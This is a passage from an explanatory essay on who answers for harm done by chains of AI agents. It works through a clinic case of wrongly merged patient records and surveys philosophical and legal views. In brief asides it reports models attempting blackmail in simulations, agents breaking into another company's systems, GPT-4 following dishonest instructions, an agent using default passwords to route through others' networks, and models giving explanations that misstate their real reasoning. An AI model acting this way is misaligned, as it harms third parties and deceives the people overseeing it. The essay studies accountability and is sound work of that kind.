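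For the clinic's agent, the equivalent would be a named person at the seller who collects reports of wrongly merged patient records and can change the checks or disconnect the tool. This would not have helped the first patient, but it would make a second case much harder to excuse.

### Many hands in computing

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to software. She found many hands at four levels. A company produces the software, and often no one in it is responsible for every decision. Separate groups write different parts, some of which come from outside the company. The finished system depends on other systems that may be unreliable. The fault may also lie in the hardware, or in how the hardware and software fit together. Nissenbaum returned to the problem with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic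 Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

All four levels exist in the clinic case, and machine learning adds to them. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies now reuse whole trained models as well as code, and that each model is already the work of many people. Developers build a model for general use, and someone else applies it to a specific task. If it then causes harm, it may be unclear whether the developers should have stated its limits or the user should have tested it. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

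Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability, and each makes it harder to tell who is responsible when many people are involved. One is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose developers can say that any particular error was among the expected 6%. The tool maker could say the same of its wrong match. But expecting some errors doesn't mean that this one was hard to avoid, and programmers now blame carelessness for some bugs that their predecessors thought unavoidable.

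Another barrier is blaming the computer. Once people have heard that "the agent cancelled it", they tend to look less hard for a human contribution. A leader who accepts full responsibility has much the same effect, because the public gets a name and the inquiry stops. The remaining barrier is that software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them in the terms of service.

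### When the problem truly arises

Thompson applies the phrase "many hands" even where it is merely difficult to say who is responsible. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use it more narrowly in a 2015 book. As quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they say the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any individual. This excludes cases where the responsible individuals are merely hard to identify, and pure accidents, for which the group is not responsible either.

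They also distinguish five senses of responsibility, each with its own version of the problem. In the clinic's case, there may be no problem of many hands in the strict sense about who deserves blame, because somebody at the seller was probably careless. But there may well be one about who had an obligation to find out how the matching worked. The companies together ought to have made sure that someone asked, though it may not have been any particular person's job.

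The clinic, the seller and the tool maker may not form a collective. Van de Poel and his co-authors recognise three kinds: organised groups, people acting jointly, and people with no common aim who could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. The seller and the tool maker plausibly belong to the third kind, since they had a contract and either could have raised the matter in an email. If the agent had found the tool itself during the run, the two companies might never have heard of each other, and it would be odd to expect them to have organised.

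In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) argue that it is too quick to conclude "in principle" that individual responsibility falls short, as Thompson suggests it does. In later work, they separate two things that Thompson's phrase covers. In a responsibility void, no individual is responsible for the outcome, while in fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of it. The clinic case looks like fragmented responsibility, since the tool maker may answer for a crude matching rule, the seller for relying on it, and the clinic for not telling the patient in time.

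### When some of the hands are programs

Thompson's method assumes that an investigator can ask each contributor what they knew, who instructed them and whether they objected. In the clinic's run, the contributors nearest to the harm were programs. Nearly all of Thompson's excuses would apply to the cancelling subagent. It did what the lead agent asked, it had no sign that the list was wrong, and another subagent would have done the same. We would test an employee's excuses by questioning them, and the prospect of blame would give the employee a reason to take more care. The subagent no longer exists, so we can't question it, and blaming it can't make it more careful.

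Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that the chain of command in human organisations eases the problem of many hands by settling who is ultimately responsible. Systems of agents differ, in his view, because a lead agent has authority only in name and has little access to its subagents' reasoning, while a subagent controls the action but lacks information about the wider purpose.

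Thompson would reject the first half of this comparison, since he denies that we can tell from the chain of command who is morally responsible. A human director also sees little of what goes on below. The more important difference is that people in the middle of an organisation can notice problems and object. A receptionist who had met both patients would have stopped at the second appointment and asked about it. The subagent had only the information that the lead agent and its tools had given it. Replacing the receptionist therefore removes someone whom we could have blamed and who might also have prevented the harm.

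Programs may be able to take over part of this role. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) proposes software agents that can explain themselves when asked, and illustrates the idea with an invented earthquake rescue. A supply robot arrives hours late, and its human operator asks why. The robot answers that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. A rule had stopped it from requesting a new map because the old one was less than a day out of date. The operator shortens the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. Several drones later stop working, and a supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician.

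The robots' answers are useful for fixing the rules, but the operator is found at fault. Explanation is also easier in this example than it is for current agents, because these robots follow explicit rules and can report which one applied. Solozobov warns that a language model may explain its output by citing constraints that had no effect on that output.

So we have to apply Thompson's test to the people further back, and here his advice to describe outcomes specifically can mislead. On an oil rig, a more specific description usually points to a person, but in the clinic's run it points to the lead agent, the program that wrote the faulty check. To find a person, we have to look for a more general decision, such as the one by the seller's employee to let the lead agent write its own checks without requiring a comparison with the clinic's records.

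Under Thompson's test, that employee can be held responsible, because the test covers omissions and does not require foresight of the exact mistake. The same may be true of whoever bought the agent for the clinic without asking how it told patients apart, and of someone at the tool maker if its documentation did not explain the matching rule. For this case, that is probably enough people. But the result depends heavily on what we think each of them should have done, and there is no settled standard for how closely a seller must supervise the prompts its product writes.

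It will apply to fewer people as agents make more of the decisions during the run. If the lead agent had also chosen the tool, the only relevant human decision might have been to let agents choose tools at all. Someone made that decision for thousands of tasks at once, and the excuse "I could not have known" becomes more believable the further the decision is from the harm. Thompson's later proposal suits this situation better than his original test, because an overseer can be responsible for a general policy and for changing it when errors are reported.

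But the proposal works best inside one organisation. An overseer at the seller could disconnect the matching tool, but could not order the tool maker to start comparing addresses. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises the same difficulty about automated cars, which often come from networks of developers with no clear hierarchy.

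## The view that whoever delegates to the AI must answer for it

A simpler answer than Thompson's is that the clinic is responsible for the result, however many other programs the agent used, because it delegated the task.

On this view, someone can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. People do not normally escape a duty by arranging for someone else to perform it. If a temporary receptionist had lost the booking, the patient would still have expected the clinic to apologise and put things right. The clinic also benefits from delegating, decides how much to delegate and can stop. Even if Matthias is right that nobody is to blame, the patient can therefore still turn to the clinic.

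### Tigard's argument

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that pessimists who want to halt AI and optimists who want to bridge the responsibility gap both wrongly assume that the gap exists. In Danaher's summary of the argument, there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a responsible human. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, the demand for a responsible party is unfounded, as it would be after a lightning strike.

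If the second possibility is true, most of what Matthias said is right. He could agree that no one is to blame and add that this is what worries him.

Tigard gives a more helpful account of why we hold people responsible. In a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, he says we often do so because we want them to learn and the future to go better, not necessarily because they deserve to suffer. If that is the purpose, it makes sense to demand changes from designers and users even when it is unclear whether they are to blame.

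*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) uses the philosopher David Shoemaker's definition of answerability, under which people are answerable for an action if they could in principle say why they did it instead of something else. The clinic's manager could say why the clinic used an agent instead of a receptionist, and why nobody checked the list, but not why the cancelling subagent went ahead instead of asking a question. In this sense, the manager is answerable for the decision to delegate, but not for each decision the software then made.

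In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) doubt that measures against designers can target the right harms. They imagine a spam filter that catches an email with a child's positive HIV test, and the child dies untreated. The developers knew that the filter would sometimes catch legitimate emails but could not have known which. Søgaard and Stamatiou see no principled way to separate a neural network's foreseeable errors from its unforeseeable ones, so they think developers must be responsible for all of them or none. They argue that human actions raise the same problem and conclude that the technology has not created a new responsibility gap.

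The choice between all and none seems too stark, since we make rough judgements of foreseeability all the time. It is also less of a problem for answerability than for blame, because a company could answer for every error its filter makes without being to blame for each one. Søgaard and Stamatiou mention one reason it should, which is that developers profit when their networks work and so should bear the cost when the networks fail. The same reasoning applies to a clinic that saves a receptionist's wages by delegating to an AI.

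### Königs's doubts

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks when such gaps occur and why they matter, without denying that they exist. He defines a gap as a case in which an autonomous system's autonomy is the reason no one can justly be blamed for what it did.

Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not predict what it would do, but she is obviously to blame. So responsibility gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. But someone who takes proper care with an ordinary machine is also blameless if it causes harm. He challenges those who believe in the gap to describe behaviour that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous. This is a good challenge, and the knowingly taken risks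 discussed earlier make it harder to meet.

Many writers fear that responsibility gaps will make people careless, because it would be unjust to blame them, punish them or make them pay. Königs replies that careless people remain blameworthy, so they still have a reason to take care. He also questions whether it is always unjust to make people pay for damage they blamelessly caused.

He has the engineer design, build and operate the vehicle alone to set aside the problem of many hands. In the clinic's case, the patient would struggle to show which company was careless, so the threat of blame gives each one less reason to take care. This is one practical reason to make a single party answer without proof of fault.

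### Goetze's moral entanglement

If the delegator need not be at fault, something else must explain why the delegator should answer and not a passer-by. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, finds a reason in ordinary life. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what it is to be a parent.

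Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement". It exists when it is unclear where a person's agency ends and something else's behaviour begins. For example, parents have shaped their children and owners have trained their dogs, though children and dogs act for themselves. Goetze also uses Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would find it strange if he felt no more than a bystander does, and we would expect him to want to make things right.

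People entangled with a harm have reason to take on some of the duties of a person who was to blame for it, such as apologising, compensating the victim or explaining what happened. In Goetze's view, the people who build an AI system are entangled with it because they chose its training data and goals and decided when it was ready. Those who deploy it are entangled too, because they determine its inputs. The builders also have a duty to repair the system, since they are best placed to do so.

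Goetze's idea of entanglement explains why an apology from the clinic would be appropriate and one from the compute provider would be odd. It helps less in choosing between the clinic and the seller, because both are entangled and Goetze offers no rule for dividing the duties. Goetze also measures the strength of an entanglement by how central the connection is to a person's identity, which is a problem because an engineer who takes pride in the profession would then owe the patient more than a colleague who regards it as just a job. It would be better to measure the connection by what each person did and what role they accepted.

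### How the law reaches a delegator

The law has several ways to make one party pay for harm caused by another person, an animal or a thing. All of them predate software that can start other software.

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. The injured person has to show that the worker was an employee, committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, and did so as part of the job.

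The second step is difficult with software because a program has no legal duties. It therefore cannot be negligent, so there is no wrong for the employer to be liable for. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to ask whether the company authorised the agent's conduct. A court could also ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. A receptionist who cancelled an appointment without comparing two addresses might well be found negligent.

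A chain of agents also raises the question of whose "employees" the subagents are. The clinic bought a product designed to start them, so it would be hard to argue that the lead agent had no permission to do so. The matching service is more like an outside contractor, and a client is usually not liable for a contractor's mistakes. But courts hold that a client cannot pass certain duties to a contractor, including some duties to patients.

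Negligence concerns the delegator's own carelessness, including carelessness in choosing or supervising whoever does the work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's rule as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. The patient would have to show that the clinic owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the harm by doing so.

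Nobody at the clinic chose the matching service or read the lead agent's prompts. The clinic therefore had to take care earlier, when it decided what the agent could connect to, which actions needed approval and who would review its work. It is not yet clear how much care is enough. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that what seems reasonable now may look negligent once the industry has firmer standards.

Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Goetze notes that the law applies it to explosives, dangerous materials and sometimes damage by livestock and pets. For strict liability to work, the law must specify which activities it covers and who counts as the keeper. The keeper of an AI subagent could be the clinic, the seller or the model developer. A rule that named whoever gave the first task as the keeper would be the easiest for patients to use, since they would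 not have to learn how the software worked.

Such a rule would make the clinic pay for the tool maker's error. The clinic would then have to recover the money from the seller, and the seller from the tool maker. Contracts between businesses can arrange this without limiting what the patient can claim. But if an agent finds a tool on its own during a job, the only contract may be the tool maker's standard terms, which probably disclaim liability.

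Goetze thinks strict liability solves the wrong problem, because it doesn't settle whether the person who pays should also apologise or feel regret. That is true, but a patient with a bill for emergency treatment may care more about being compensated.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. It applies to those who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. The state Assembly approved it by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, describes it as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

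The law would stop the clinic from arguing that it is not liable because the agent did it, but it does not create strict liability, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for a claim. It also expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The clinic could argue, for example, that no reasonable clinic would have foreseen the wrong merge, or that the tool maker was more at fault.

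Matthias's argument can therefore be restated in terms of foreseeability, and the outcome will depend largely on whether courts think it enough that the general kind of error was foreseeable.

The law also applies only to people who developed, modified or used AI. If the matching tool follows a fixed rule, it may fall outside the state's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output. A tool maker that used no AI of its own might still be free to blame the clinic's agent.

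### Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed a broader scheme based on medieval English animal law. Farrar (2026) writes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that medieval law treated most domesticated dogs as safe and regulated dangerous ones through their owners, while people tolerated foxes but tried to eliminate wolves. The scheme similarly sorts AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

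| | Someone is accountable | No one is clearly accountable |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that advises businesses | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

One analogy compares AI systems to animals. The owner of an AI that resembles a Pomeranian or a pit bull has to fix its mistakes and compensate the people it harms, but the pit bull kind needs closer regulation. If the AI is more like a fox, its creator might be liable only for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

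The scheme has the advantage that a patient needs to know only who owned the agent. Judging how dangerous the agent is is harder, because the risk depends on the use as well as the software. An agent that tidies a calendar looks low-risk until one of the appointments is for chemotherapy, and a lead agent can change the use during a run. Ownership was also divided in the clinic's case, because its agent included a tool with a different owner.

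The wolves are the least settled category. Farrar's example of something close to a wolf is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. But everyone knew whose agents they were. They were more like a wolf that escapes from a zoo, and it would be strange if the zoo became less answerable because its animal was too dangerous to control. It would be better to reserve the category for systems that have no identifiable owner.

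### Burgess on accepting an output

The animal scheme treats the agent as a single thing with an owner. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, examines the parts of the chain using Promise Theory, a framework he has long applied to networks of independent programs. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. Someone who throws a ball, for example, cannot promise that anyone will catch it.

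From this he derives the Downstream Principle. Whoever receives an output can accept it, refuse it or get a second one from elsewhere, so the receiver is responsible for accepting it. In his account, the language model is responsible for accepting a prompt, and the agent is responsible for accepting the model's reply and acting on it. If a tool returns a false result, the agent is responsible for rejecting it.

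In the clinic's case, the matching subagent accepted the tool's output, which treated two patients as one person, and the lead agent accepted the merged list. The cancelling subagent relied on that list to cancel, and the appointment book accepted the cancellation. The checking subagent then checked the work against the same list, and the manager accepted a message that the duplicates were gone.

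Most of these receivers were programs. Burgess thinks we could extend responsibility to AI agents where tracing it further becomes impractical, but for now he gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility. He also gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain. If the seller counts as the owner and the clinic as the user, both are responsible.

Burgess is right that a receiver should not trust an output merely because it arrived, which is what the checking subagent did. But a receiver that is free to refuse an output may have no way to tell that it is wrong. The matching subagent could perhaps have looked up the addresses, but the manager saw only one positive sentence. It seems fair to hold receivers responsible for accepting an output only if they had some reason and means to check it.

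The principle could also excuse suppliers too easily. Burgess makes exceptions for serious bugs, tools that do not do what their makers advertised, and negligent policies. These exceptions are important because a company that sells a service for matching medical records has presumably promised that its matches will be more reliable than guesses.

Taken literally, the principle would make even the patient responsible, since the patient was the last to receive anything. Burgess avoids this by requiring the agent to clean up any mess that affects third parties. Unlike the patient, the clinic chose to use the chain, so the decision to delegate explains responsibility better here than the acceptance of an output.

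### Do people behave worse when they delegate?

There is also evidence that people behave worse when they can hand the act to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one, 597 people reported ten private rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make a little more money by lying.

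Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others gave the job to a machine in one of three ways. They wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll, chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player's data to train the machine, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the results:

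| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| :- | :- |
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing its training data | About half |
| By setting a goal | 12–16% |

People cheated most when they did not have to specify a lie. Some who turned the dial towards profit may not have pictured exactly what the machine would do, so the last figure may partly reflect thoughtlessness. That would also be worrying, because people usually give AI agents a goal and leave the details to the software.

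In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and other people or language models carried them out. When the instructions were fully dishonest, people complied 42% of the time in the die task and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. An explicit ban on cheating in the user's instructions reduced compliance more than the other safeguards tested. The models are now several generations old, so newer ones may comply at different rates, but the results about the people who delegate should hold for longer.

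Only a few cents were at stake, and the clinic's manager had no wish to cheat anyone. But a manager under pressure might tell an agent to "free up as many appointments as possible" and prefer not to know how. If delegators had to answer only for what they explicitly requested, they would have a reason to keep their instructions vague. Making them answer for the result removes that reason.

### When the delegator could not have prevented the harm

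Suppose the clinic had tested the agent thoroughly and had a person check every list, but the tool maker changed its matching rule overnight and the checker missed one bad merge. The clinic is in the position of Williams's truck driver. It still owes the patient an apology and a new appointment, but it may not be able to fully explain the error, because only the tool maker knows what changed. A clinic that expects to answer for its agents should therefore insist on a contractual right to its suppliers' records.

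Whether someone who delegates to an AI should also have to pay for the damage it causes depends partly on who they are. A business can buy insurance, spread the cost over its customers and choose a different product next year. A pensioner who asks a phone app to book a hotel can do very little of this, and may not know that the app starts other agents. If one of those agents damages the hotel's booking system, it seems unfair to make the pensioner pay. The company that sells the app also delegates, and the reasons for holding delegators responsible apply much more strongly to it.

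Chesterman (2026) argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. The delegator can then no longer stop the harm, but may still have started it.

### When the delegator cannot pay or cannot be found

Victims can collect only as much compensation as the defendant can pay. A small clinic might close after one large claim, and an agent that works quickly for many customers could do more damage than its delegator could cover. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for drivers, or let victims also claim from the seller and the model developer. Model developers may be hard to hold liable, since Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for them.

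Sometimes nobody knows who the delegator is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an anonymous user whose agent hires people through an online labour platform. One such site, RentAHuman, lets AI agents advertise physical jobs and relies on cryptocurrency. If the user vanishes, the victim is in much the same position as after a hit-and-run. Someone may well be to blame, but the victim can't get an explanation or money from them. Rules requiring platforms to identify their customers would help more than a better theory of responsibility.

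### When the law requires intent

This view is hardest to apply in criminal law, because many crimes require a guilty state of mind. Krook describes a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime with the help of hired people. The user did not intend the crime, the AI has no legal capacity for intent, and the workers may not know they are involved in it. One advertisement on RentAHuman asked for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of a club in Barcelona. Someone hired in the same way to deliver a parcel could unknowingly be helping with a theft.

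If the user intended the crime, the law has less difficulty, since it can treat a person who uses an innocent helper as the offender. The law has a gap when the user was merely indifferent. Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and making it a crime based on intent to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. He would also make developers liable for public harm and systemic risks.

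Strict liability is easier to defend when the penalty is compensation than when it is prison. It would be wrong to imprison the clinic's manager for a crime they neither intended nor risked, or to convict a courier who had no reason to be suspicious. Recklessness is a better basis for punishing delegators, because it covers people who knew their agent might break the law and told it to go ahead. It could also cover some people who, like the participants with the dial, set a profitable goal and leave the dishonest part to the machine.

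## The view that the AI system itself should answer

Holding delegators responsible works badly when they took every reasonable precaution, have no money or have disappeared. Some philosophers and lawyers think that the AI system itself could be held responsible in these cases. Their argument starts from the fact that the law already holds companies responsible, as well as the people who work in them.

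### How a group can be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. List (2021) extends the argument to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. On this account, an agent has:

- states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs
- states that represent how it would have things be, which work like goals
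- the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs

A company that raises its prices because it expects demand to grow meets all three conditions. Pedestrians on a street and villagers building a well together do not, because each person still acts as an individual. As evidence that companies and states really are agents, List says that economists and political scientists cannot make sense of their behaviour without treating them as agents.

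A company's beliefs can differ from those of most of its directors, although a sceptic might answer that the two are always the same. Suppose the clinic's three directors are deciding whether to buy an AI agent. They agree to buy it if it is both safe and affordable, and to vote on each requirement separately.

| Director | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should the clinic buy it? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
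| Mehta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olsen | Yes | No | No |
| Price | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board that followed the majority on all three questions would contradict itself. Because these directors agreed to vote on the two requirements, the clinic buys the agent, although two of the three think this is a mistake. If they added a third requirement, that the agent be legal, and each director doubted a different one, every requirement would pass by two votes to one and the clinic would buy an agent that none of them wanted.

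Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved more generally that a group cannot always stay consistent if it settles every question by majority vote or a similar rule. List infers that it may be implausible to hold the members responsible for what such a group does.

The three directors would not escape responsibility so easily, because they all agreed to the voting rule and could have reopened the question when they saw the result. List accepts that members can be responsible for carrying out a group's decision, for authorising it or for designing the procedure behind it. But he thinks their combined responsibility may still be less than we would assign to one person who had done the same thing.

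Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that we can avoid some of these gaps in responsibility by holding the company itself responsible, under criminal as well as civil law.

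### From companies to AI

List regards a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why a computer system could not be. He compares the system's designers to the parents of an adult, who helped shape their child but are not normally responsible for what the child does now.

The lead agent and its subagents in the clinic case, taken together, seem to meet the three conditions for agency. The merged list represented two patients as one person, the goal was to remove duplicates, and the cancelling subagent acted accordingly. A lead agent could also reproduce the directors' vote. If it asked three subagents whether two bookings were for the same patient and whether they were for the same treatment, and followed the majority on each question, it might cancel an appointment that two of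 the three subagents would have kept.

But each subagent also meets the conditions separately, and by List's reasoning we should count the whole run as a further agent only if we can't explain what happened without doing so. With four agents we probably can, because we can follow what each of them did. When a thousand agents work on one proof, nobody can follow each contribution, so treating the whole run as one agent becomes much more useful.

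Responsibility requires more than agency, since a cat has beliefs and goals but we do not hold it responsible for killing a bird. List also requires that an agent be able to judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have access to the information needed to make it, and control the choice. The clinic's agents controlled the cancellation and could perhaps have looked up the addresses. Their ability to make moral judgements is harder to assess. List wrote in 2021 that AI systems did not yet meet his requirements. Today's language models come closer than the systems he had in mind, since they can discuss whether a cancellation would be wrong and they refuse some requests on moral grounds.

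List also wants to be able to challenge a responsible agent and hear its reasons. A company still exists after a disaster and has money to pay compensation and procedures it can reform, whereas the clinic's four agents no longer exist and never owned anything.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. It might have to be backed by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability fill a gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This second objection is a good one if the aim is to find someone to blame, but it matters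 less for compensation, because an insurer can agree to pay without being at fault.

### How many AIs?

To hold an AI system responsible, people first have to know which system it was. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) introduces this problem with a hypothetical set in 2030. The Claude app on someone's phone offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the owner accepts. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a network-analysis service based on GPT-7, while a cluster of small open-source Qwen agents examines the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the home's devices, then reports that the connection could improve by 60% and offers to show the technical details, but the owner declines.

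Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using default passwords to connect through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and an agent identifying itself as a particular build of Claude had authorised one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that agent, and the Qwen agents shut down months ago.

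Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there are in this story. Claude and its copies could be one agent or eighteen. The GPT-7 service might be a separate agent because another company made the model, or part of the same agent because it worked on the same plan. The Qwens may be too simple to count as more than extensions of the others.

Identifying who acted involves two problems. The first is establishing thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, much as a bank's identity checks tie a payment to a customer. Even this is difficult, because one agent can impersonate another, and people who might be liable have a reason to make their agents hard to trace. The second is establishing thick identity, which distinguishes one AI agent, with stable goals of its own, from others. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs thick identity to penalise the AI that caused the harm.

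### Why they want more than human liability

Arbel and colleagues accept that humans should often be liable. But the human may be dead, abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. Even when none of this is true, they think holding only humans liable will prevent too little harm.

They imagine a legal system in which, if a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, the victims' families could hold only Wal-Mart liable. Sometimes the company should pay, for example if a manager ordered the killings or ignored obvious warnings. Usually, though, it could not have known what the employee was planning. The employee did know and could easily have prevented the murders, so the law needs to be able to threaten the employee directly.

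They argue that the same is true of AI agents. An agent's goals emerge from its training data, the rewards it received in training, its standing instructions and the user's request, and no human fully controls or observes the combination. In simulations, leading models have sometimes attempted blackmail without being asked to. If people had to monitor every decision, there would be little point in delegating.

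The comparison with an employee leaves out some of the control that people have over software. Unlike an employer, a model developer can, in effect, test a thousand copies of a system before using it and change its character after it behaves badly, although the results are unreliable. Liability for developers and sellers can therefore prevent some harms that liability for an ordinary employer could not.

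If the law does penalise AI systems, it has to count them correctly, and the right way to count them depends on what they are trying to achieve. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for her sister, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as separate. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and hand over her savings so that no court can seize them, and the law has to penalise both.

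### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. A public registry would record its owners so that anyone could trace its actions to a person, which would solve the problem of thin identity.

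Each A-corp would have a digital certificate controlled by a private key. The owner would give the key to a managing AI, which could issue more limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. The GPT-7 service could read the settings and give advice but could not hire MeshBoost. A bank or shop dealing with one of these agents would check the agent's token against the registry within milliseconds, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine.

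The law would treat anything an agent did with a valid token as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not use a subagent's misuse of authority as a defense. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, although courts could make them pay more if, for example, they had underfunded the A-corp or mixed its money with their own. Arbel and colleagues would tighten this rule if experience showed that it left owners with too little liability.

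They think registration should eventually be compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public, because victims often cannot choose whom they deal with. A pedestrian, for example, cannot check a vehicle's certificate before it hits them. Wyoming and Tennessee offer some legal precedent, since both already recognise organisations governed by a "consensus algorithm".

If the clinic's agents had worked for an A-corp, the patient could have sued the A-corp without learning how the software worked. The records would show which token was used to cancel the appointment and who had issued it. But the cancellation would still have gone through, because the subagent had permission to cancel appointments and a token cannot show that two records belong to the same person.

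It would also matter who owned the A-corp. If the clinic owned it, the patient would gain little, since the clinic already owes its patients a duty of care. If the seller owned it, the patient would have another defendant, but perhaps one with very little money.

### Why A-corps might develop coherent goals

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to organise themselves into units with coherent goals, so their proposal does not require anyone to look inside an AI system and count the agents. Their argument starts from an AI agent's need for resources. Whatever its task, an agent cannot run without computing power and can usually do more with more money, so a legal penalty that takes these away makes its goals harder to achieve.

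The managing AI therefore has a reason to be careful about sharing control. Suppose one copy of Claude controls an A-corp's money and is booking a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. If the first copy hands over its key, the money may be spent on the wrong flight, and the law will not undo the purchase. It would do better to let the other copy research taxi prices and extend its permissions only if it proves reliable, much as companies do with new employees.

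Some managing AIs will get this wrong. An A-corp whose agents pursue conflicting goals will waste its assets, run out of computing power and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect most of the surviving A-corps to have agents with compatible goals. Such an A-corp would also have a reason to obey the law, since paying damages would leave it less to spend on its goals.

The argument is ingenious, but no A-corps exist to test it on. Ordinary companies are only limited evidence for it, because many survive for decades while their departments work against each other. An A-corp also needs to keep its money to survive, and it can do that by harming people and getting away with it. It will become law-abiding only if victims can find out what happened and courts respond quickly enough.

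Another difficulty is that an AI has less reason to protect an A-corp's assets if the human owner can take them as dividends and close the A-corp down. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals, but many owners would probably prefer to keep the money.

### Drawing the boundary of an agent

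The A-corp is one of several ways to decide where one AI agent stops and another begins. These ways give very different answers for the clinic.

| Boundary | What it counts in the clinic case | Main difficulty |
| :- | :- | :- |
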